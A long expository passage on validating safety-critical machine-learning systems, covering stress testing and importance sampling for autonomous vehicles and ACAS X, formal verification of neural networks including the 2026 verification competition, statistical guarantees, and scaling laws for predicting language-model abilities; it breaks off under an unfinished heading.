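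Scenario libraries can't cover dense traffic. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, each of the eight cars nearest the test vehicle has 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, which makes 33⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, combinations at each step. Libraries therefore tend to contain short scenes with few other road users.

The share of scenes that a system passes also doesn't measure how safe it is, because some scenes are much more common than others. Suppose drivers meet a sharp cut-in once in 10,000 kilometres and a wrong-way driver once in 10 million. A system that crashes in 1 percent of cut-ins will have one such crash every million kilometres. That is ten times as often as it would crash into wrong-way drivers, even if it hit every one it met. The National Academies recommend that public data sets for safety-critical learning divide each task into scenarios and state how severe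 the harm in each could be. Developers would then have to keep the risk low under a range of assumptions about how common the scenarios are.

### Searching by closeness to failure

A guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. The tester defines a number that falls as a run gets closer to failure, such as the smallest gap between two cars, and an optimisation program changes the scene to reduce it. If a car cutting in 30 metres ahead leaves a smallest gap of 6 metres, and one cutting in 20 metres ahead leaves 2 metres, the program might try 15 metres next. A pass-or-fail result would not have shown that the second run came closer to a crash. Engineers call this falsification, and *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms and tree search among the methods they use for it.

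The failures a search finds are not always useful. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learning program that controlled the simulated conditions found that dense fog disabled the car's perception and made it stop in the middle of a drive. This is a serious fault if the car is meant to drive in dense fog. Otherwise, the test should have checked whether the car detects the fog in time and stops somewhere safe. Other simulated crashes are unavoidable, such as when an oncoming car swerves across the road at the last moment.

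Adaptive stress testing deals with this problem by looking for the likeliest failure. In the version that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe, a learning agent chooses the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind or another pilot's manoeuvres, and receives a score for each run:

- At each step it receives log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s.
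- If the run ends in failure, it receives a large bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses d points, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable run that ends in failure gets the highest score. For example, a failure that takes ten disturbances, each with probability 0.1, scores −23.0 before the bonus. A failure that takes one disturbance with probability 0.001 and nine with probability 0.9 scores −7.9 and is about four million times more likely.

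Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The American aviation regulator supplied the system as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search agent could control only the seeds of the simulator's random numbers. Replaying the same seeds reproduces a run exactly, so the agent could return to a promising moment and try other continuations. It searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18 of them. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the agent found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, ACAS X told all three aircraft to climb at the same rate, a fault that the developers already knew about.

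The agent was trying to cause near-collisions, so the 18 percent of searches in which it succeeded does not measure how often the system fails. A later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in about 0.017 percent of nearly six million simulated encounters based on the same traffic model. The encounters in the other 82 searches were not necessarily safe, because the agent may have missed a way to cause a near-collision.

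A variant of adaptive stress testing rewards the agent for making one system fail while another stays safe. Across 2,700 encounters, it found 10 in which ACAS X could fail where its predecessor did not, and 22 in which the reverse was true. A self-driving car company could use it to compare a new software version with the last one before putting the new version on the road. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the basic method to cars, with a neural network as the agent. It found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and did so with less effort. But *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that such searches tend to settle on a single failure and miss the others.

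### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling lets testers cause failures often and still estimate how rare they are. Let p(x) be the probability of run x in natural traffic, and q(x) its probability in a test that makes dangerous events more common. The tester draws n runs from q and weights each crash by p(x)/q(x):

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

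Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 natural runs, and the system crashes in 2 percent of those cases and never otherwise. Its real crash rate is 2 in a million, so 10,000 natural runs would probably contain no crash. If the tester makes the cut-in happen in half the runs, 10,000 runs will contain about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash is given a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, which is the cut-in's natural probability divided by its probability in the test. The weights add up to about 0.02, and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives about 2 in a million.

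The estimate is right on average if q gives every crash possible in natural traffic some chance of occurring, but the estimate from a single test can still be far off. Suppose the system also crashes in one ordinary run in a million, which makes its real rate 3 in a million. The test has only 5,000 ordinary runs, so in 99.5 percent of tests none of them crashes, and the tester reports about 2 in a million. In the other 0.5 percent, an ordinary crash, which has a weight of 2, raises the estimate to about 200 in a million.

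Choosing a good q is therefore the hard part, and Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to do it. The network sets the probability that a particular vehicle makes a dangerous move at a particular moment, while most of the simulated vehicles behave naturally most of the time. Ordinary training failed because almost every step of driving is too uneventful to affect whether a crash happens. The researchers discarded those steps, 99.3 percent of the total in one experiment, and trained on the rest.

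The trained traffic made the car crash in 3.2 of every 1,000 runs, 20,000 times as often as natural traffic did. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from 234 million natural runs, within the precision of the test. To estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, the method needed 91,000 runs on average instead of 190 million, a 2,100-fold reduction. The reduction is smaller than 20,000-fold because the uneven weights raise the number of crashes needed for the estimate from 30 to about 290. At a simulated German roundabout, the number of runs needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760.

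The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while its software responded to simulated vehicles around it. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that testing in natural traffic would have taken more than 20 million runs on each.

The saving depends on how the network learns. When the researchers trained it only on traffic that it was controlling, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the real crash rate. The method varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, which are two of the six layers in a standard description of driving scenarios. It did not vary weather or road signs, which are in other layers.

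### Mapping where a system fails

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera. They varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. After each round of tests, their program fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure for every untested combination of angle and distance, and how uncertain each prediction is. The program then picked three combinations to test next: one where the prediction was uncertain, one on the predicted boundary of the failing region, and one inside that region.

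The network failed in 571 of 999 runs, but its estimated failure rate was 0.58 percent. The program chose test points where failure was likely, then weighted the finished map by how common each angle and distance would be in real landings. Random sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs.

An artificial problem with a known answer shows that finding failures can conflict with estimating their rate. With 90 runs, testing only inside the predicted failing region produced failures in 71 percent of runs, but the estimated rate was wrong by 22 percent. Testing only the most uncertain points produced failures in 4 percent of runs, and the estimated rate was wrong by 4 percent. Combining both kinds of point with a third gave the smallest error, 3.6 percent, with failures in 30 percent of runs.

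The estimate also depends on assumptions about real use. Moss and colleagues assumed that descent angles vary around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. A network that failed only above 4.5 degrees would then have a failure rate of 0.13 percent, but the rate would be 0.62 percent if the standard deviation were 0.6. Adding variables also makes the map much larger. Their two-variable map had 500 × 500 points, and a five-variable map at the same resolution would need 31 trillion.

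| Method | What the tester gets | Estimate of the failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Random driving | Few failures, in natural proportions | Yes, but slowly |
| Scenario library | Results in chosen situations | Only with data on how common each situation is |
| Guided search | Failures, often of one kind | No |
| Adaptive stress testing | The likeliest failure found | No |
| Importance sampling | Many failures, each with a weight | Yes |
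| Bayesian mapping | A map of the failing regions | Yes, most easily with few variables |

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a language model to direct the search. A person first lists categories, such as weather and background, and the options in each. Based on the results so far, the language model picks one option per category. A tool then turns these options into an image, runs the system under test on it and reports a pass or a fail. Gaussian processes, one for each category, track the results and override the language model's choice in a set fraction of steps. At the end, the language model describes the failures.

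The researchers tested AutoODD on a small network that reads coloured digits, with 100 combinations of digit and colour. They had removed every 7, every cyan digit or ten random combinations from the network's training data. They also tested AutoODD on AirTrack, which detects other aircraft in camera images, over 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. AutoODD did much better when the failures had a pattern than when they were random. It did worse when the language model could query the Gaussian processes itself than when the model was overridden, partly because the model sometimes repeated a test.

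Martin and colleagues describe the reduction in samples as significant, but they show it only as curves and give no number. In the experiment without 7s, it can't have been more than about ninefold. If the network failed on 7s of every colour, testing the combinations in random order would take 92 tests on average to find all ten failures, and no method could find them in fewer than ten.

### Deciding whether the search was wide enough

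When a search stops finding failures, testers still have to judge whether it covered enough cases. They can't use the zero-failure bound, because it assumes that runs are a random sample of real use. With a list of scenarios, they can count how many combinations they have tried. For continuous variables, Moss and colleagues lay a grid over the possible inputs and measure the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, counting any distance above the grid spacing δ as δ. Coverage is 1 minus the average distance divided by δ. If four grid points are 0, 0.5δ, δ and 2δ from the nearest test, coverage is 1 − (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.375. The runway tests scored 0.68, but the score covers only angle and distance, so even a perfect score would leave rain untested.

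Other researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network, because the code coverage used for ordinary software is too easy to achieve. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the neural networks they tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. In a six-neuron example, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 lowers coverage from 67 percent to 17 percent.

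DeepXplore alters images both to raise neuron coverage and to make several similar networks disagree. The disagreement acts as a test oracle, since if one network steers right and the others left, at least one is probably wrong. One driving network correctly steered left on an image, but on a slightly darker copy it steered right, into a guardrail. The method found thousands of errors in 15 networks. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that such searches find faults because they look for misleading inputs, and that high coverage probably contributes little.

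Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether higher neuron coverage goes with finding more defects, using 2,095 sets of test images and eight networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 results, higher coverage went with less natural images. They warn against generating tests to maximise coverage, though they don't call the measure useless. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title.

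Newer measures have problems too. Neural Coverage, introduced in 2023, scores how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score can fall when testers add tests. If a neuron's outputs are +10 and −10, their variance is 100, but adding +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's creators avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it varied by up to 10.42 percent. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

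Counting distinct faults is more informative. If the runs are a random sample, the number of fault types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs, estimates the chance that the next run will reveal a new type. Twelve such types in 4,000 runs would mean a chance of about 0.3 percent. This method, called the Good–Turing estimate, doesn't work for guided searches because their runs are not a random sample.

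### The gap between simulator and world

All these methods measure how a system behaves in the simulator. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, aircraft sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay. The simulation also left out the early warnings that real pilots receive about nearby traffic, which made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are. If a simulator pauses while a driving model computes, a slow frame does no harm, whereas a real car would keep moving. Feng and colleagues' track tests avoided this timing problem by using a real car that had to respond in real time, although the other traffic was still simulated.

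Gao and colleagues' driving models did much better in the simulators their developers had used than in others, so a pass rate partly reflects the choice of simulator. To measure the gap between simulation and reality directly, testers have to run the same cases in both. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative selection of the safe approaches and comparing the network's outputs with its outputs in simulation, though they had not yet done so.

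Such a comparison should include many cases that the system passed in simulation. Suppose testers fly 50 approaches on which the runway detector failed in simulation and 50 on which it passed. In flight, it fails on 30 of the simulated failures and one of the simulated passes. If the simulated failure rate was 0.58 percent, the real rate is about 0.0058 × 0.6 + 0.9942 × 0.02, or 2.3 percent, which is four times the simulated rate. Most of these failures come from approaches that the detector passed in simulation. Even if all 50 simulated passes had also passed in flight, the upper limit on the real failure rate for approaches that pass in simulation would be 6 percent.

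Some newer simulators are learned models. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) generates video from several car cameras at once, and in 2026 Waymo described a model that generates both camera and lidar data. For the AirTrack tests, Martin and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to create background images, then added aircraft that followed recorded flight paths. They also cite work from 2025 that searches for dangerous behaviour by varying the prompts given to a traffic simulator.

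A learned simulator adds a second black box to the test. If AirTrack misses an aircraft in a generated thunderstorm, the cause may be the storm or a flaw in the image. Finding the aircraft doesn't show that AirTrack would find it in a real storm, because the generated one may have been milder. People inspecting the images may not notice small flaws that affect a neural network. The generator also doesn't show how common a scene is in real use, so testers need separate data to estimate a failure rate. They can compare results on generated and real images of ordinary rain, but they may have no real images of the rare conditions for which a learned simulator is most useful.

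## Proving properties of a neural network

When a search in simulation stops finding failures, testers still don't know whether any remain. Formal verification can settle this for a narrow claim by proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. Suppose a hospital alarm uses a small network that reads heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Its specification requires an alert whenever the heart rate is between 140 and 200 and saturation is between 70 and 85 percent. The alarm could pass a million tests in that range and still fail on an untested combination. A proof would cover every combination in the range but none outside it, such as those with a heart rate of 139.

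Unlike the search methods, verification usually requires access to the network's weights. A program does the calculation, so nobody has to understand the weights. However, a tester who can only send the system inputs and read its outputs usually cannot produce a proof.

### A small example

A verification question specifies a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The program checks the claim that no input in the set produces a forbidden output. It can refute the claim by finding a counterexample, prove it by showing that none exists, or run out of time and leave the question open.

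Most tools handle networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If we know whether each unit's input is positive or negative, the whole network reduces to a linear function, which standard methods can analyse exactly.

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two units, and its input x lies between −1 and 1. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, passes the range of possible values through the network one unit at a time. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

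Splitting the problem by the sign of x removes the slack. If x is zero or more, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

### Avoiding most of the cases

A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ such cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. They showed how to turn a well-known type of logic puzzle, in which a set of true-or-false conditions must all hold at once, into a question about a network. For example, the condition "at least one of a, b and c is true" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which equals 1 if any of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A program that answered every verification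 question quickly would also solve all these puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

Many practical questions are easier than the worst case, partly because tools can replace intervals with straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the program adds these bounds, x cancels and y is at most 1, so the program doesn't need a split.

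Bounding each ReLU with a line is not always enough to prove a true claim. Let y = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) over the same range, and suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, but the best lines give only y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so the program splits on the sign of x. When x is negative, both units output 0, so y = 0. When x is positive, the first unit outputs x, and a line with α = 1/2 for the second gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This proves the claim with two cases instead of four, because the program doesn't need to split on the second unit's state.

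This procedure is called branch-and-bound. The program calculates a bound for each case, discards the cases where the bound proves the claim, and splits the others again. In a 300-unit network, discarding a case after ten splits eliminates up to 2²⁹⁰ combinations at once.

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from the value its input should produce, repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits on a unit only after several repairs. Katz and colleagues illustrate it on the two-unit network above, looking for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. The program starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. It then raises the first unit's output, the first unit's input and x to match, and sets the second unit's input to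 −0.5. Every constraint now holds, so the program has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older avionics, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Engineers therefore trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

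They first used one network, then replaced it with 45 smaller ones to get answers faster. Each network handles one of five previous advisories combined with one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five options: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

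Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on just one. Reluplex proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. It proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold in 41 networks when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but it ran out of time on the other four. It also proved four properties of single networks, including that one advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is close and approaching from the left. It ran out of time on another property, that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

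The other two properties were false. One held that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification. The counterexample to the other property showed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which simulations had already revealed. Retraining was planned to fix it.

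These proofs were slow. The 41 proofs about distant aircraft took 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits. Proofs can take much longer when they cover a larger set of inputs. Around one input, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the advice stays the same for changes of up to 0.01, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### From single answers to whole encounters

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output. In flight, the system works in a closed loop and gives new advice every second, perhaps from a different network. Proving that the aircraft avoid each other therefore also requires a model of how they move.

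Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove this under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each run of a network, so that the number of possible inputs was finite. They then started from every possible near collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, and worked backwards in one-second steps through the situations that could have led to it. If a chain of steps reached a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, the system had failed to prevent that near collision.

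The search usually found such a chain in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. The switch happened as the angle to the other aircraft passed 180 degrees, which made its value jump from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

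They proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second (about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres an hour), after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the version with rounding, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to fly that version. They found a near collision at 964 feet a second when using the original networks.

Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and found an average of 17 near collisions per batch. Most involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. The fastest drone in any of them was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a same-altitude near collision with the drone flying at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one batch in fourteen would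 be expected to contain a near collision.

The networks were an early prototype, so these failures are not evidence about other versions of ACAS Xu. Other closed-loop proofs have succeeded on simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two open-source imitations of early ACAS X designs. Bak and Tran cite one analysis of the horizontal imitation that took 227 hours of processor time, even though both aircraft had fixed speeds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a set of manoeuvres already proved safe for an unlimited time, then checks whether the network always chooses one of them. This avoids simulating the encounter step by step.

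### The 2026 competition

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on cloud computers of equal cost. Researchers propose the networks and questions, and each question has its own time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

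The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines line-based bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 percent. Nearly a third of the questions concern very small sentence classifiers, and it solved 91 percent of the rest. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and then calculates bounds without splitting, solved 1,551.

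The table gives the winner's results on six of the 24 sets.

| Networks | Weights in each | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
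| Photograph classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including some that had originally taken days or gone unanswered. The winning tool took less than three seconds on most of the 186.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner answered every question about VGG-16 but failed to answer more than a third of those about the much smaller vision transformers. Some VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the designers of the transformer set had removed questions that were easy to prove or refute. Because the choice of questions affects the results, the 94 percent is not an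 estimate of how often verification would succeed on a new network.

The tools can also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, in one case. False proofs are especially hard to detect. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the winner reported proofs for 123. ACT received full credit because the competition doesn't check proofs and no other tool found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Until then, a developer who uses a verification result in a safety case would do well to confirm it with a second tool.

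### Specifying what a camera sees

An engineer can define "aircraft directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles, but there is no formal definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Proofs about image networks therefore usually establish only local robustness, which means that the network's classification of a given image stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a set amount. This is much weaker than safety, since a network that consistently misses a pedestrian can still be locally robust.

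The changes are often tiny. One set of 100 questions in the competition covers camera movements of as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a robot's camera moves between frames. The winner proved that the label stayed the same in 93 of those questions. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that independent changes to pixels can represent sensor noise but not a change in brightness or scale.

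Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network labelled 84 percent of test images correctly and was provably robust on 66 percent to pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. Another, assessed for changes of up to 8/255, was correct on 57 percent and provably robust on 35 percent. Accuracy this low would be too low for a car that has to recognise pedestrians.

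Attaching a second network that generates the images can make the specification more meaningful. In another competition set, a generator produces a picture of a car ahead from five numbers, including the car's distance. The network being verified then estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The winner proved 8 of these 21 claims, refuted 12 and left one unsolved. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they share a weakness with tests in learned simulators.

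The sentence classifiers, some of which are meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, raise a similar problem. A language model converts each question and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the smallest box that contains those lists. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample there may not matter in practice.

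### Rounding errors

Many verification methods treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterward gives 0. Doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A network can therefore give a forbidden output on real hardware even though a proof in exact arithmetic rules it out. It may also behave differently on two processors that add the same numbers in a different order.

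The verifiers round numbers too. Reluplex resets part of its calculation when the accumulated error exceeds one in a million, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer. In earlier competitions, organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers to the same question and both be right under the rules. Since 2026, the organisers have required a counterexample's input to satisfy the limits exactly, and they run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output counts as forbidden only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof.

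Engineers can allow for rounding errors by proving a stricter limit than they need. If they can show that rounding never changes y by more than 0.01, proving in exact arithmetic that y is at most 1.49 guarantees that the computed value stays at or below 1.5. Some tools, such as PyRAT, also account for rounding in their own calculations when they run on an ordinary processor. Neither precaution helps if the company later installs the network on hardware with larger rounding errors.

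### Guarantees short of a proof

Today's largest models are far too big for these tools. VGG-16 has the most weights of any network in the competition, but some openly released language models have a trillion weights, more than 7,000 times as many. A software agent is even harder to verify, because its behaviour depends on the servers it acts on and few of its requirements have a precise specification.

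*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a perfect network is an unrealistic aim for real applications because failures are too easy to find. It recommends statistical guarantees that limit how often a network fails when inputs arrive in their usual proportions. A network that fails on one input in ten million cannot be proved never to fail, but it would meet a limit of one failure per million inputs. Such a guarantee may be acceptable for a hospital alarm, but not for a system whose inputs an attacker can choose.

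Some statistical guarantees do not depend on the size of the network. Suppose testers draw 999 inputs at random and record the highest output. The chance that the next random input produces a higher output is at most 1 in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to produce the highest. Two competition tools, NNV and n2v, use a more elaborate version of this idea, called conformal prediction. The guarantee can fail if the distribution of inputs changes. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) instead maps the parts of the input set where a network behaves safely, with a probabilistic guarantee. Its test cases include ACAS Xu.

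Durand and colleagues applied the statistical approach to aircraft certification, where engineers cannot trace requirements to individual weights. They chose not to analyse the network's internals, partly because designs change quickly and partly because formal verifiers were slow and limited to small, simple networks. Verifiers can now handle VGG-16 and small transformers, which weakens the second reason, but there is still no formal definition of a runway in an image.

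Their argument has four main steps:

- The developer lists the conditions in which the aircraft will operate and how common each one is.
- A hazard analysis sets the highest acceptable failure probability for the network's task.
- A separate team keeps a set of test data that the developers never see.
- A statistical program, of the kind that Moss and colleagues used to map runway-detection failures, estimates the failure probability across the operating domain.

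Durand and colleagues give illustrative figures in which failing to detect the runway may happen once in 10,000 approaches, but an error in the aircraft's pitch angle only once in a billion. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure to support the first figure and 3 billion to support the second. The argument therefore depends on giving the network a limited task and using conventional components to check and restrict its output. Durand and colleagues add that EASA considers an estimated failure probability necessary but not sufficient for certification. The estimate also depends on how accurately the developer has described the operating conditions.

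Later work has kept looking for designs that are easier to certify. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes designing the network with a safety net. Bak and Tran suggest keeping their rounding step in the finished system, so that engineers can check the network by running it on every rounded input that matters. This works for networks of any size and type, but only if they have few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five, whereas VGG-16 has 150,528. Even if each of those could take only two values, there would be 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ images to check.

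## Predicting what a larger model will be able to do

The methods described so far test existing systems. A company about to spend months training a larger language model, and the people who must prepare safeguards for it, also want to know in advance what the model will be able to do. Discussions of whether this is possible often mix three claims: that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows, that its scores on particular tasks jump, and that nobody could have foreseen the jumps. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Many of the jumps matter to users whatever their cause, and researchers have forecast some of them a short way ahead.

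### Prediction error falls smoothly

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. In pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11 percent.

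Scaling laws describe how the loss falls. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give the usual form for models that train on the same number of tokens:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N is the number of weights, L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. Suppose L∞ is 1.7, α is 0.3 and a model with 1 billion weights has a loss of 2.40. Increasing the model's size can reduce only the 0.70 above L∞, and each tenfold increase halves that amount. The formula predicts a loss of 2.05 for 10 billion weights and 1.88 for 100 billion.

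Similar curves hold for computing power and data. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that these curves span more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer can estimate a large model's loss quite well before training it. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text. If it falls from 2.05 to 1.88, an engineer can't tell from that whether the model can now repair a server.

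### Scores that jump

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They infer that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They measure scale mainly in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens.

On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

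Experts made a wrong forecast based on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that its design might be the reason and proposed training a different type of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a design like GPT-3's and about eight times the compute.

Wei and colleagues add that better training data can make an ability appear in smaller models. They also found that, on six tasks where scores jumped as models grew, the loss on the correct answers fell steadily among small models whose scores were still close to chance, so the models were improving in a way the scores didn't measure.

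### How the choice of score can produce a jump

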